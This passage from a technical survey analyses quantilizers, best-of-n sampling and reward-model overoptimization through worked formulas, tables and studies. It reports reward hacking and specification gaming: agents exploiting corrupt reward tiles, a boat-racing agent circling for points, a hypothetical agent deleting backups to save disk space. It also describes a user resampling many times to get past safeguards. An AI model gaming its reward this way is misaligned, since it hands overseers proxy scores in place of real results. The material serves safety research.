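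*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that raising the acceptable level of risk can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The table shows an example. The average saving rises all the way down the second column, so a developer who watched only that column would have no warning between q = 0.05, where the guarantee is still positive, and q = 0.01, where the agent always deletes the backups.

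The theorem is about a developer who knows almost nothing about the hidden cost, but extra knowledge can justify a different policy. One suggestion is to skip the top of the list and sample from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. This range holds a tenth of the reference's probability, so it has the same ratio cap as the top tenth, but its average score is lower. Skipping the top helps only if the developer has reason to think the highest scores are the least trustworthy, which is often plausible but an additional assumption.

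### When outputs can be better than they look

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) analyzes the case where hidden benefits are possible. The true value of an output is now its proxy reward plus a hidden reward, positive or negative. The developer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the reference. Carey reasons that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the written goal but must then demonstrate it. The best policy depends on the limits on the hidden reward.

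| Limits on the hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer | average r under π − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Full optimisation or imitation | the larger of (highest r − c) and (average r under p − k) |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | average r under p − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's guarantee. A positive c weakens it, because hidden benefits in the reference's usual outputs can mask larger hidden harms elsewhere. If actions in the cloud-computing example can be up to 1 better than they look, the best q rises from 0.3 to 0.55 and the guarantee falls from 7.9 to 6.0.

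In the second row, no quantilizer between imitation and full optimisation can beat both of them. Suppose no action can have a hidden loss of more than 5. Full optimisation, which always chooses the action with the highest score, then guarantees 20 − 5 = 15. The 0.3-quantilizer guarantees only 4.6, because all five of its actions could have the full loss while hidden benefits among the other five keep the reference's average at −0.5. Imitation guarantees slightly more than that quantilizer, and it would also beat full optimisation if the largest possible loss were 50.

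In the third row, the only safe choice is to copy the reference exactly. Any other policy takes some action more often than the reference does and another less often. If the first action has a large enough hidden loss and the second a hidden benefit that cancels it under the reference, the policy's expected value can be arbitrarily low.

Carey also points out a weakness in methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, any single action has zero probability under the reference distribution, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the possible loss is unbounded. A quantilizer therefore has to sample its actions at random.

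### Early experiments

The 2017 and 2019 quantilizer experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small agents in simple games. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see a false reward in some states in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there.

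Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and for every threshold δ at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more. At worst, all the corrupt states appear to be above the threshold but have a true reward of 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least δ·(1 − f/(1 − δ)). This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent gets at least about 0.94. Everitt and colleagues proved that under the same conditions two agents that optimise fully, one of which tries to correct for the corruption, can lose nearly all the possible reward.

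They then tested the idea on a small grid. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38. The method works when good high-scoring options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

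Randomness alone didn't protect the agents. Softmax, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value, earned only 0.11 with four good tiles. Everitt and colleagues explain this weakness with a case where many actions lead to the same corrupt state, so a random choice of action nearly always ends there. A quantiliser that chooses among states counts the corrupt state only once. The same concern arises with text, where one harmful answer can have thousands of phrasings. With a trusted reference, the number of phrasings doesn't matter, because their combined probability is only what the reference gives to that answer.

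Carey used recordings of people playing three games, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, the goal is to get a car out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. There were 901 recordings.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. There were 3,835 recordings.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracts a penalty for time spent doing this. There were 380 recordings.

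The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction q of the recordings. Carey describes using q between 0.125 and 0.5, but plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

In all three games, reinforcement learning got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger q were barely better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" suggests a stronger result than this. The results also don't match the theory, which gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, the one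 game in which the hidden reward is never positive.

Carey gives two reasons for the mismatch. The quantilizers had access to only a sample from the human distribution, and the trained networks only approximated the policy in the theorem. The sample was often tiny, with about 38 recordings left for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball at q = 0.01. Nothing enforces the ratio cap on a network trained on four games, so these results are better evidence about imitation from small datasets than about the guarantee.

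### Objections to quantilizers

One objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimiser limited to a short message. Imagine a long, fixed list of random draws from the reference. A fraction q of them belong to the top q, so one probably appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. Specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 for q = 10⁻⁶. A perfect optimiser that can send that many bits, plus a small constant, could therefore do as well as the quantilizer. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers add nothing.

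The equivalence holds for performance, but the effect of the bits depends greatly on what they select from. Twenty bits encode only two or three characters of free text, but they can pick out the best of a million plans that a careful person might have written. The objection also restates the safety guarantee, because the number of bits is the max-divergence in base 2. With 7 bits of selection, any harm is at most 128 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

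A quantilizer's usefulness depends heavily on its reference distribution. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands would need a very small q, which would make its guarantee worthless. If people steering the robot by remote control succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over an imitation of them should beat them with only two bits of optimisation. Two systems that use the same number of bits may also carry different risks because of how they work internally, since an optimiser that searches for the best plan might find ways to affect the world outside its official output.

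*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, meaning one trained to reproduce the distribution of its data. The natural choice of trusted distribution is a language model trained on human writing and asked how a good person would accomplish the task. A developer who wants better answers can instead ask how a good and extremely capable person would do it. Quantilizing improves the answers further, but by choosing outputs that are less likely under the trusted distribution. These may include text that a deceptive AI would write while posing as a brilliant biologist. The post also objects to the amount of computation required, because the number of draws grows as 1/q while the bits of selection grow only as log(1/q). At q = 10⁻⁶, a million draws give about 20 bits, and a larger model might be a better use of the computing power.

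One reply in the comments is that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that optimise without any reference. On this view, they suit cases where the reference really is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The same commenter thinks that the larger danger is a reference that was unsafe to begin with, and that a developer could reduce the running cost by training a second model on the selected outputs. (The second model would need its own check, since training doesn't preserve the ratio cap.)

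A developer can prove more about conditioning on a high score than about prompting for an "extremely capable" person. Conditioning an accurate model on a score in the top 5% gives exactly a 0.05-quantilizer, which makes no output more than 20 times as likely as it was under the original model. Prompting changes the distribution by an amount that has no bound set in advance. A developer who does both has to treat the prompted model as the reference and establish its risk from scratch.

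The bound requires a limit on hidden benefits, but hidden costs only need a finite average under the reference distribution. Another comment gets this backwards, claiming that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit.

A more practical difficulty is that the high-scoring actions may be the harmful ones. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The comparison works only if the top fraction is still a large heap. If the reference does harm 1% of the time and those outputs all score highest, every output of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is harmful, which the bound allows because p(E)/q = 1. A developer therefore needs q to be many times larger than p(E), and needs enough safe outputs with good scores to make such a q useful. If harm is the only way to score well, the proxy reward is a bad one and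 no choice of q will fix it.

Everitt and colleagues give a more hopeful example from a boat-racing game, where an agent learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. They estimate that a quantilising agent could give up the extra 20% and choose at random from many ways to win.

Finally, a quantilizer might hand its work to a system without the same limits. MIRI's answer is that building a maximiser would be very unlikely under a sensible reference distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. If the action has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it with probability at most 10⁻⁷. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilization rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. An ordinary engineer might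 well write a program that maximises a score, and if that is common under the reference, the cap gives little protection. The cap also applies to one decision at a time, so a long series of individually ordinary actions can add up to something that would almost never happen under the reference.

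## Best-of-n: how far selection moves the output distribution

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs independently from the reference model, scores each one with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one. It requires only a choice of n, whereas a quantilizer needs a cut-off score for every prompt. The distribution of the best-of-n output is simple enough to write down exactly.

### The distribution of the winning draft

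Give each output a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference's outputs that score no higher. Suppose for now that scores never tie and that every single output has a negligible probability, as is roughly true of long answers. The percentile of one draw is then uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands at or below percentile u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so this is also the likelihood ratio:

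π(y)/p(y) = n·u^(n−1).

With n = 16, the median output is 0.0005 times as likely as under the reference, an output at the 90th percentile is 3.3 times as likely, and the best output is 16 times as likely. Only outputs above the 83rd percentile become more likely.

The divergences follow from this formula:

- The ratio is largest at u = 1, so the ratio cap is n.
- The log-ratio is ln n + (n−1)·ln u, and ln u averages −1/n under the new distribution, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.
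- The squared ratio averages n²/(2n−1) under the reference. Subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared divergence of (n−1)²/(2n−1).

For n = 16, the maximum probability ratio between the best-of-n distribution and the original is 16, the KL divergence is 1.84 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 7.26. These values don't depend on what the score measures, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the samples. Mroueh derives corresponding formulas for total variation and for Rényi divergence, which at order α is ln(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1).

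### Sixteen drafts and a one-in-a-million harm

The ratio cap also has a proof without calculus. The program can return a harmful output only if at least one of the n drafts is harmful, so

π(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − p(E))ⁿ ≤ n·p(E).

This holds when scores tie and when outputs repeat. It holds even if the selection rule is designed to pick a harmful draft whenever there is one, so it doesn't depend on the scores being accurate.

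The next table shows what a developer can conclude about best-of-16 when the reference does harm once in a million outputs.

| What the developer knows | Bound on π(E) |
|---|---|
| The procedure, best-of-16 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 is 2.52 nats | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chi-squared divergence is 7.26 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| KL divergence is 1.84 nats | 0.165 |
| Total variation is 0.78 | 0.78 |

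All five rows describe the same policy. A developer who knows only that the policy is 1.84 nats from its reference has to allow for a 16.5% chance of harm. If the developer also knows that the policy picks the best of 16 drafts, the bound is about 10,000 times lower.

### Short answers and the KL formula

For years, researchers reported ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. A language model's outputs are discrete, so each one occupies a slice of the percentile scale as wide as its probability. Let F(y) be the share of the reference's outputs that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. Then

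π(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

and the likelihood ratio of y is the average of n·u^(n−1) over its slice. Averaging within slices evens out the ratios, which can only lower the KL divergence.

Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs with scores 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if every draw produces it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the policy therefore approaches always giving the better output, and its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, and grows without limit.

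The disk-space script from earlier falls between these extremes. Best-of-16 over its four outputs deletes the backups 14.9% of the time, deletes temporary files 85.1% of the time and almost never does anything else. Its KL divergence is 1.06 nats rather than 1.84.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two draws from the reference are identical. For a long essay, that probability is usually tiny. But for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20 in their tests with Gemma 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The formula errs by overestimating how far selection moves the distribution, so guarantees calculated from it still hold.

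A low KL divergence at one value of n doesn't mean it will stay low at larger values. In one example from the literature, there are five possible outputs. The best-scoring one has probability 10⁻⁴, and the others are equally likely. At n = 100, the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats because best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best output. Once n is in the tens of thousands, best-of-n regularly returns the rare output, and the divergence approaches 9.2 nats.

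Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs only ε, the reference's probability for the output that the program returned:

(1−ε)ⁿ·[ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ]·ln([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

The estimate treats the returned output as the top slice of the percentile scale and everything below it as continuous. It is close to the old formula when nε is small and to ln(1/ε) when nε is large. In the two-output example, it correctly gives 0.69 nats at n = 16. Its average is conjectured never to be below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random trials are consistent with this, but it remains unproven. The estimate also varies a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring output may or may not appear, so a developer should not base a safety guarantee on it.

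### A quantilizer with the same cap

A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same ratio cap as best-of-16: neither makes any output more than 16 times as likely as the reference does. Beirami and colleagues analyse the quantilizer as "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps drawing until an output reaches a threshold score. They compare the two methods by win rate, the chance that a method's output beats a fresh draw from the reference. This equals the output's average percentile. For best-of-n it is n/(n+1), because the fresh draw has a 1/(n+1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 draws. For a quantilizer it is 1 − q/2.

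| Policy | Largest ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 0.941 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 15 | 0.969 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.84 | 5.3 | 0.920 |

The quantilizer scores higher than best-of-16 when both have the same cap on how much they can multiply an output's probability, as the optimality theorem requires. Best-of-16 reaches the full factor of 16 only at the very top of the score ranking, and 36% of its outputs come from below the top sixteenth. If the two are instead matched on KL divergence, best-of-16 scores higher, but its largest probability ratio is 2.6 times the quantilizer's.

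The choice therefore depends on what the developer wants to limit. Beirami and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how well a policy preserves the reference's abilities, and they prefer best-of-n on that measure. They concede that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more with the same amount of computation. A developer who mainly fears rare harms should compare policies at equal caps, and would prefer the quantilizer.

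Both policies with a cap of 16 also draw 16 drafts on average. If a program makes independent draws and decides after each one whether to stop, its expected number of draws is a ratio cap, whatever the stopping rule. By Wald's identity, the expected number of harmful drafts is the expected number of draws times p(E), and the chance of returning a harmful draft can't be higher than that.

This makes it risky to use one threshold score for all prompts. On a prompt where only one draft in 10,000 reaches the threshold, the program makes 10,000 draws on average and the cap is 10,000. Limiting the number of draws restores a fixed cap. If a run took M draws, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence for that prompt, which measures how far the policy moved.

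### How much reward best-of-n gets for its KL

Best-of-n comes close to maximising reward for a given KL divergence, though it isn't designed to. The optimal policy is p(y)·exp(r(y)/β), normalised. The two are identical if exp(r/β) is proportional to u^(n−1), which means the score is a constant plus β(n−1)·ln u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this is the only case of exact equality when scores never tie. For the two to be identical, the amount by which a score falls short of the maximum must therefore follow an exponential distribution.

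Few reward models will satisfy that condition, but best-of-n can still score very close to the optimum when they don't. If the score is the percentile itself, the highest average any policy can reach at 1.84 nats is 0.9413, and best-of-16 reaches 0.9412.

Several proofs cover more general scores, each with strong assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n with n = exp(K) approaches the best policy with KL budget K as outputs get longer. The proof assumes that the model samples each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

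These results concern a limit that best-of-n doesn't approach in practice. The number of drafts has to grow exponentially with length, so a budget of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens already requires 22,000 drafts. Also, in the newer theorem, only the divergence per token between the two policies shrinks to zero, and the total can still grow. Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded scores, but for n = 16 it is always above 100 nats, too loose to be useful.

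Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found that best-of-n approaches the best possible win rate for its KL divergence, assuming outputs are continuous. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that, with a well-chosen n, the method is also optimal for win rate under people's true preferences, provided the reward model usually ranks pairs of outputs correctly. With a large n, best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors.

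Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, avoid assumptions about the model and the score. For the exponentially reweighted policy, ln(π/p) equals r/β minus a constant. Taking the average of this under π and subtracting its average under p gives

increase in average reward = β·[KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖π)].

This is the exact maximum for that policy's KL divergence, whereas the square-root limit is only an upper bound. A developer can estimate both the reward and the divergence from scored samples from the reference, before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit on both, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short of it.

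At the same KL, a policy with slightly less reward can do considerably less harm. In the disk-space example, the exponentially reweighted policy and best-of-16 both have a KL of 1.06 nats, with average scores of 2.19 and 2.15. The reweighted policy deletes the backups 25% of the time, 25 times as often as the reference. Best-of-16 deletes them 15% of the time, and it can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of 16.

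### Soft best-of-n

In best-of-n, n must be a whole number, and going from one draft to two can already double an output's probability. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a second control, a temperature λ. The program still draws n outputs, but it picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the output's score. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it becomes a single draw from the reference. Equivalently, the program can add Gumbel noise, scaled by λ, to each score and return the output with the highest total.

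If n grows while λ stays fixed, the method converges to the exponentially reweighted policy with β = λ. Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(reweighted policy ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + χ²/n),

where χ² is the reweighted policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1 it is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, which rises steeply as λ falls. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats, 14 drafts are enough at λ = 0.5, but λ = 0.1 requires about 55,000.

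The divergence can shrink faster than 1/n, which contradicts Verdun and colleagues, who also argue that no faster rate is possible in general. With two equally likely outputs, scores of 0 and 1, and λ = 1, the divergence is 0.111 nats at n = 1, 0.0066 at n = 4 and 0.0015 at n = 8. Each doubling of n divides it by about four, a rate of 1/n². The upper bound is still correct, but at n = 8 it is 0.026 nats, nearly 18 times the true value.

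Convergence to the reweighted policy is good for reward and does nothing for safety by itself, since that policy may have very large ratios. The safety guarantee comes from the sampling. Soft best-of-n returns one of n reference drafts, so no ratio exceeds n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a smaller limit for scores between 0 and R:

π(y)/p(y) ≤ n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−R/λ)).

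They state the logarithm of this as a bound on KL divergence, but their proof limits the ratio for every output, so this is also a ratio cap. The ratio for y is n times the chance that the program picks y when y is among the drafts. Even if y has the highest possible score and the other n − 1 drafts have the lowest, each of the others has exp(−R/λ) times the weight of y, which limits the chance of picking y.

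With n = 16, R = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cap is 5.3, so a one-in-a-million harm stays below 5.3 in a million. At that temperature, the cap never exceeds exp(R/λ), about 7.4, however many drafts the program draws. A developer can therefore add drafts without weakening the guarantee much, unlike with ordinary best-of-n. If a reward model's scores are unbounded, a program can clip them to a fixed range.

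### What breaks the guarantee

The cap of n requires each draft, taken alone, to follow the reference distribution for the user's prompt. Search methods that use the scores to decide what to generate next do not meet this condition. The drafts do not have to be independent for the cap to hold, because the chance that at least one of n drafts is harmful is at most n·p(E) even if they are correlated. Independence does matter for the density and the KL formula.

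Blockwise best-of-n draws n candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best one and continues from there. Each block can multiply the likelihood ratio by up to n, so after k blocks the ratio is at most nᵏ. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times (ln n − (n−1)/n). With four candidates per block and ten blocks, the KL divergence is at most 6.4 nats and the likelihood ratio at most about a million.

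Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the reference takes each one with probability 1/4, so it completes the plan slightly less than once in a million attempts. If the harmful option scores highest at every step, blockwise best-of-4 takes each step with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, and completes the plan 2.2% of the time. Best-of-4 over whole outputs generates the same amount of text but would complete the plan at most 3.8 times in a million.

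Developers select block by block because selecting among whole outputs is inefficient. Verdun and colleagues study sequences of independent symbols in which the score is an average over symbols, and find that the number of whole drafts needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with length. For 100 symbols that score 0 or 1 with equal probability, picking the best of four candidates at each position raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.94. Finding a whole sequence that good would take about 10²¹ drafts. Blockwise selection is more efficient because it can reach outputs that are extremely unlikely under the reference, which is also why it loses the guarantee.

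The number of drafts no longer caps the increase in risk if a program shows the model its best draft with some criticism and asks for a better version. The new draft follows the model's distribution for that longer prompt, and nothing limits how much likelier a harmful output is there than under the original prompt. The developer can still treat the whole process of drafting, criticising and revising as a new reference and measure its risk directly. Drafts from a reworded prompt, a higher sampling temperature or another model need the same treatment, as does a model trained to imitate best-of-n outputs. Beirami and colleagues note that such imitation was part of the training of Meta's Llama 2.

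The cap applies to one returned output, but users can also select among outputs. Someone who submits the same prompt many times and keeps the most harmful answer is running their own best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues warn that this is an effective way to get around a model's safeguards. If best-of-16 raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, a user who asks 10,000 times has about a 15% chance of seeing it at least once.

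## When the score used for selection is wrong

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, even if the scores are worthless. But the scores still determine which outputs become more likely. As n grows, the reward model's errors have more influence on which outputs are selected, and the true quality of those outputs can fall while their scores keep rising.

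### How selection finds the reward model's mistakes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many drafts is likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

The winner's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring draft to be overrated, does not by itself make selection harmful. Suppose each score is the draft's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead over the average draft is then real, however many drafts are compared, so true quality rises half as fast as the winning score. True quality falls only if the average error grows faster than the score among the highest-scoring drafts.

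For example, suppose an output's score is its percentile u, expressed as a fraction, and its true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰. The score and the true reward differ by only 0.00003 at the 90th percentile but by 0.37 at the 99th, and the top-scoring output has a true reward of zero. Under best-of-n, the score averages n/(n+1), while the true reward averages n/(n+1) − n/(n+100).

| n | Average score | Average true reward | Average overrating |
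|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.909 |

True reward is highest at exactly n = 10. By n = 100 it has lost all its gains, although the score has risen by another 0.08. As in the disk-space example, a routine check would miss the problem, because the average squared error over the reference's outputs is only 0.005.

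### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this pattern. Measuring true reward with human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for training the proxy reward models, and it also graded the outputs that those proxies selected. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward over the reference followed

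d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at n = 60, for example, the gain is used up only at around n = 690,000.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold reward in the evaluation. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline.

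Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. A fraction s of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy within a KL budget K can then gain more than

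σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2sM))).

The part with K is the square-root limit for sub-Gaussian rewards. The part with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. About 2sM of those responses are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about σ·√(2·ln(2sM)) above the average.

More data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If every response is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a third. The formula also suggests a KL budget of roughly ln(sM), since a smaller budget leaves some of the information unused and a larger one has no more information to select on. For 300,000 comparisons, this budget is at most about 13 nats. That may be suitable for the reward model, but it gives almost no protection against rare harms.

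Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The fit stayed good when they randomly flipped a third of the labels.

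The experiment rules out fast growth with M, but the exact form is less certain. A line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and the difference in fit was not statistically significant. The theorem also describes a plateau rather than a fall, because it assumes the best possible proxy, whose score is the expected true reward given the data. Selecting hard on such a score never lowers the average true reward. The decline occurs because real reward models fall short of this ideal.

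### Choosing how hard to select

If true reward has a single peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues express true reward as a function r*(u) of the proxy's percentile, which makes its average under best-of-n the integral of r*(u)·n·u^(n−1). Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition

∫ r*(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this numerically from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. In the example above, it would return n = 10. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and adjusts the temperature until the percentile and the true reward have zero covariance among the selected outputs.

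As n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward r*. Suppose r* is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score used for selection and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.99 at n = 500. Their claim holds if r* itself turns at most once as the score rises, as when a reward model is reliable up to some score and misleading beyond it. Otherwise, a search that stops at the first turning point may miss a better n.

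In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries for a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of scores. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. They were able to find the peak in true reward by tuning whenever there was one. The best setting left the reference unmodified when the proxy was misleading from the start. Aminian and colleagues also found that soft selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

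Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many drafts. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average score. Its largest likelihood ratio equals the average number of drafts, μ + 1.

Tuning n needs true scores for a calibration sample, perhaps from a judge too expensive to run on every request. It also optimises an average, so it offers little protection against rare harms. A sample of 60,000 outputs has only a 6% chance of containing a one-in-a-million harm, and a harm absent from the sample can't influence the choice of n. The ratio cap still applies, and a developer worried about rare harms may want a smaller n than the one that maximises average reward.

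### Coverage and the three-response trap

Huang and colleagues ask how much reward any selection method must lose because of errors in the score. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the reference's outputs, and let π* be a better policy that the developer would like to match. The coverage coefficient is

C = average under π* of π*(y)/p(y),

which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from p. A large C means that the reference rarely produces the outputs π* would choose, so the average error says little about how accurate their scores are. For any method, there is a case in which it falls short of π* by at least ¼·√(C·ε²).

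Best-of-n has two sources of loss. It may not draw a good answer at all, and this part shrinks roughly in proportion to C/n. It may also draw a bad answer that the reward model overrates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average overrating is at most

√((1 + χ²)·ε²),

where χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is at most n, so this part is at most √(n·ε²). In the percentile example at n = 100, the formula with the exact value of χ² gives 0.50, the same as the overrating in the table.

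The growth with n does occur in the worst case. The next table shows one version of Huang and colleagues' construction, with ε = 0.1 and C = 10.

| Response | Reference p | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.895 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.100 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Overrated | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |

Best-of-n returns the overrated response whenever at least one draft contains it. The average true reward peaks at 0.82 when n is about 30, then falls to 0.61 at n = 100 and below 0.01 at n = 1,000. For a general n, the construction gives the overrated response probability 1/(2n), so best-of-n draws it at least 39% of the time. The response's true reward is lower than its score by min(1, √(n·ε²)), the largest gap that an average error of ε allows. The loss is therefore at least 0.39 × min(1, √(n·ε²)).

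Choosing n to balance the two kinds of loss still leaves a total loss proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of n does better. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large. But if π* raises no output's probability above the reference's by more than a modest factor, best-of-n with n slightly above that factor comes close to the optimum.

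### Selection with a chi-squared penalty

Since overrating grows with the chi-squared divergence, a developer can penalise that divergence directly. The objective is

(average of r(y) under π) − (β/2)·χ²(π‖p).

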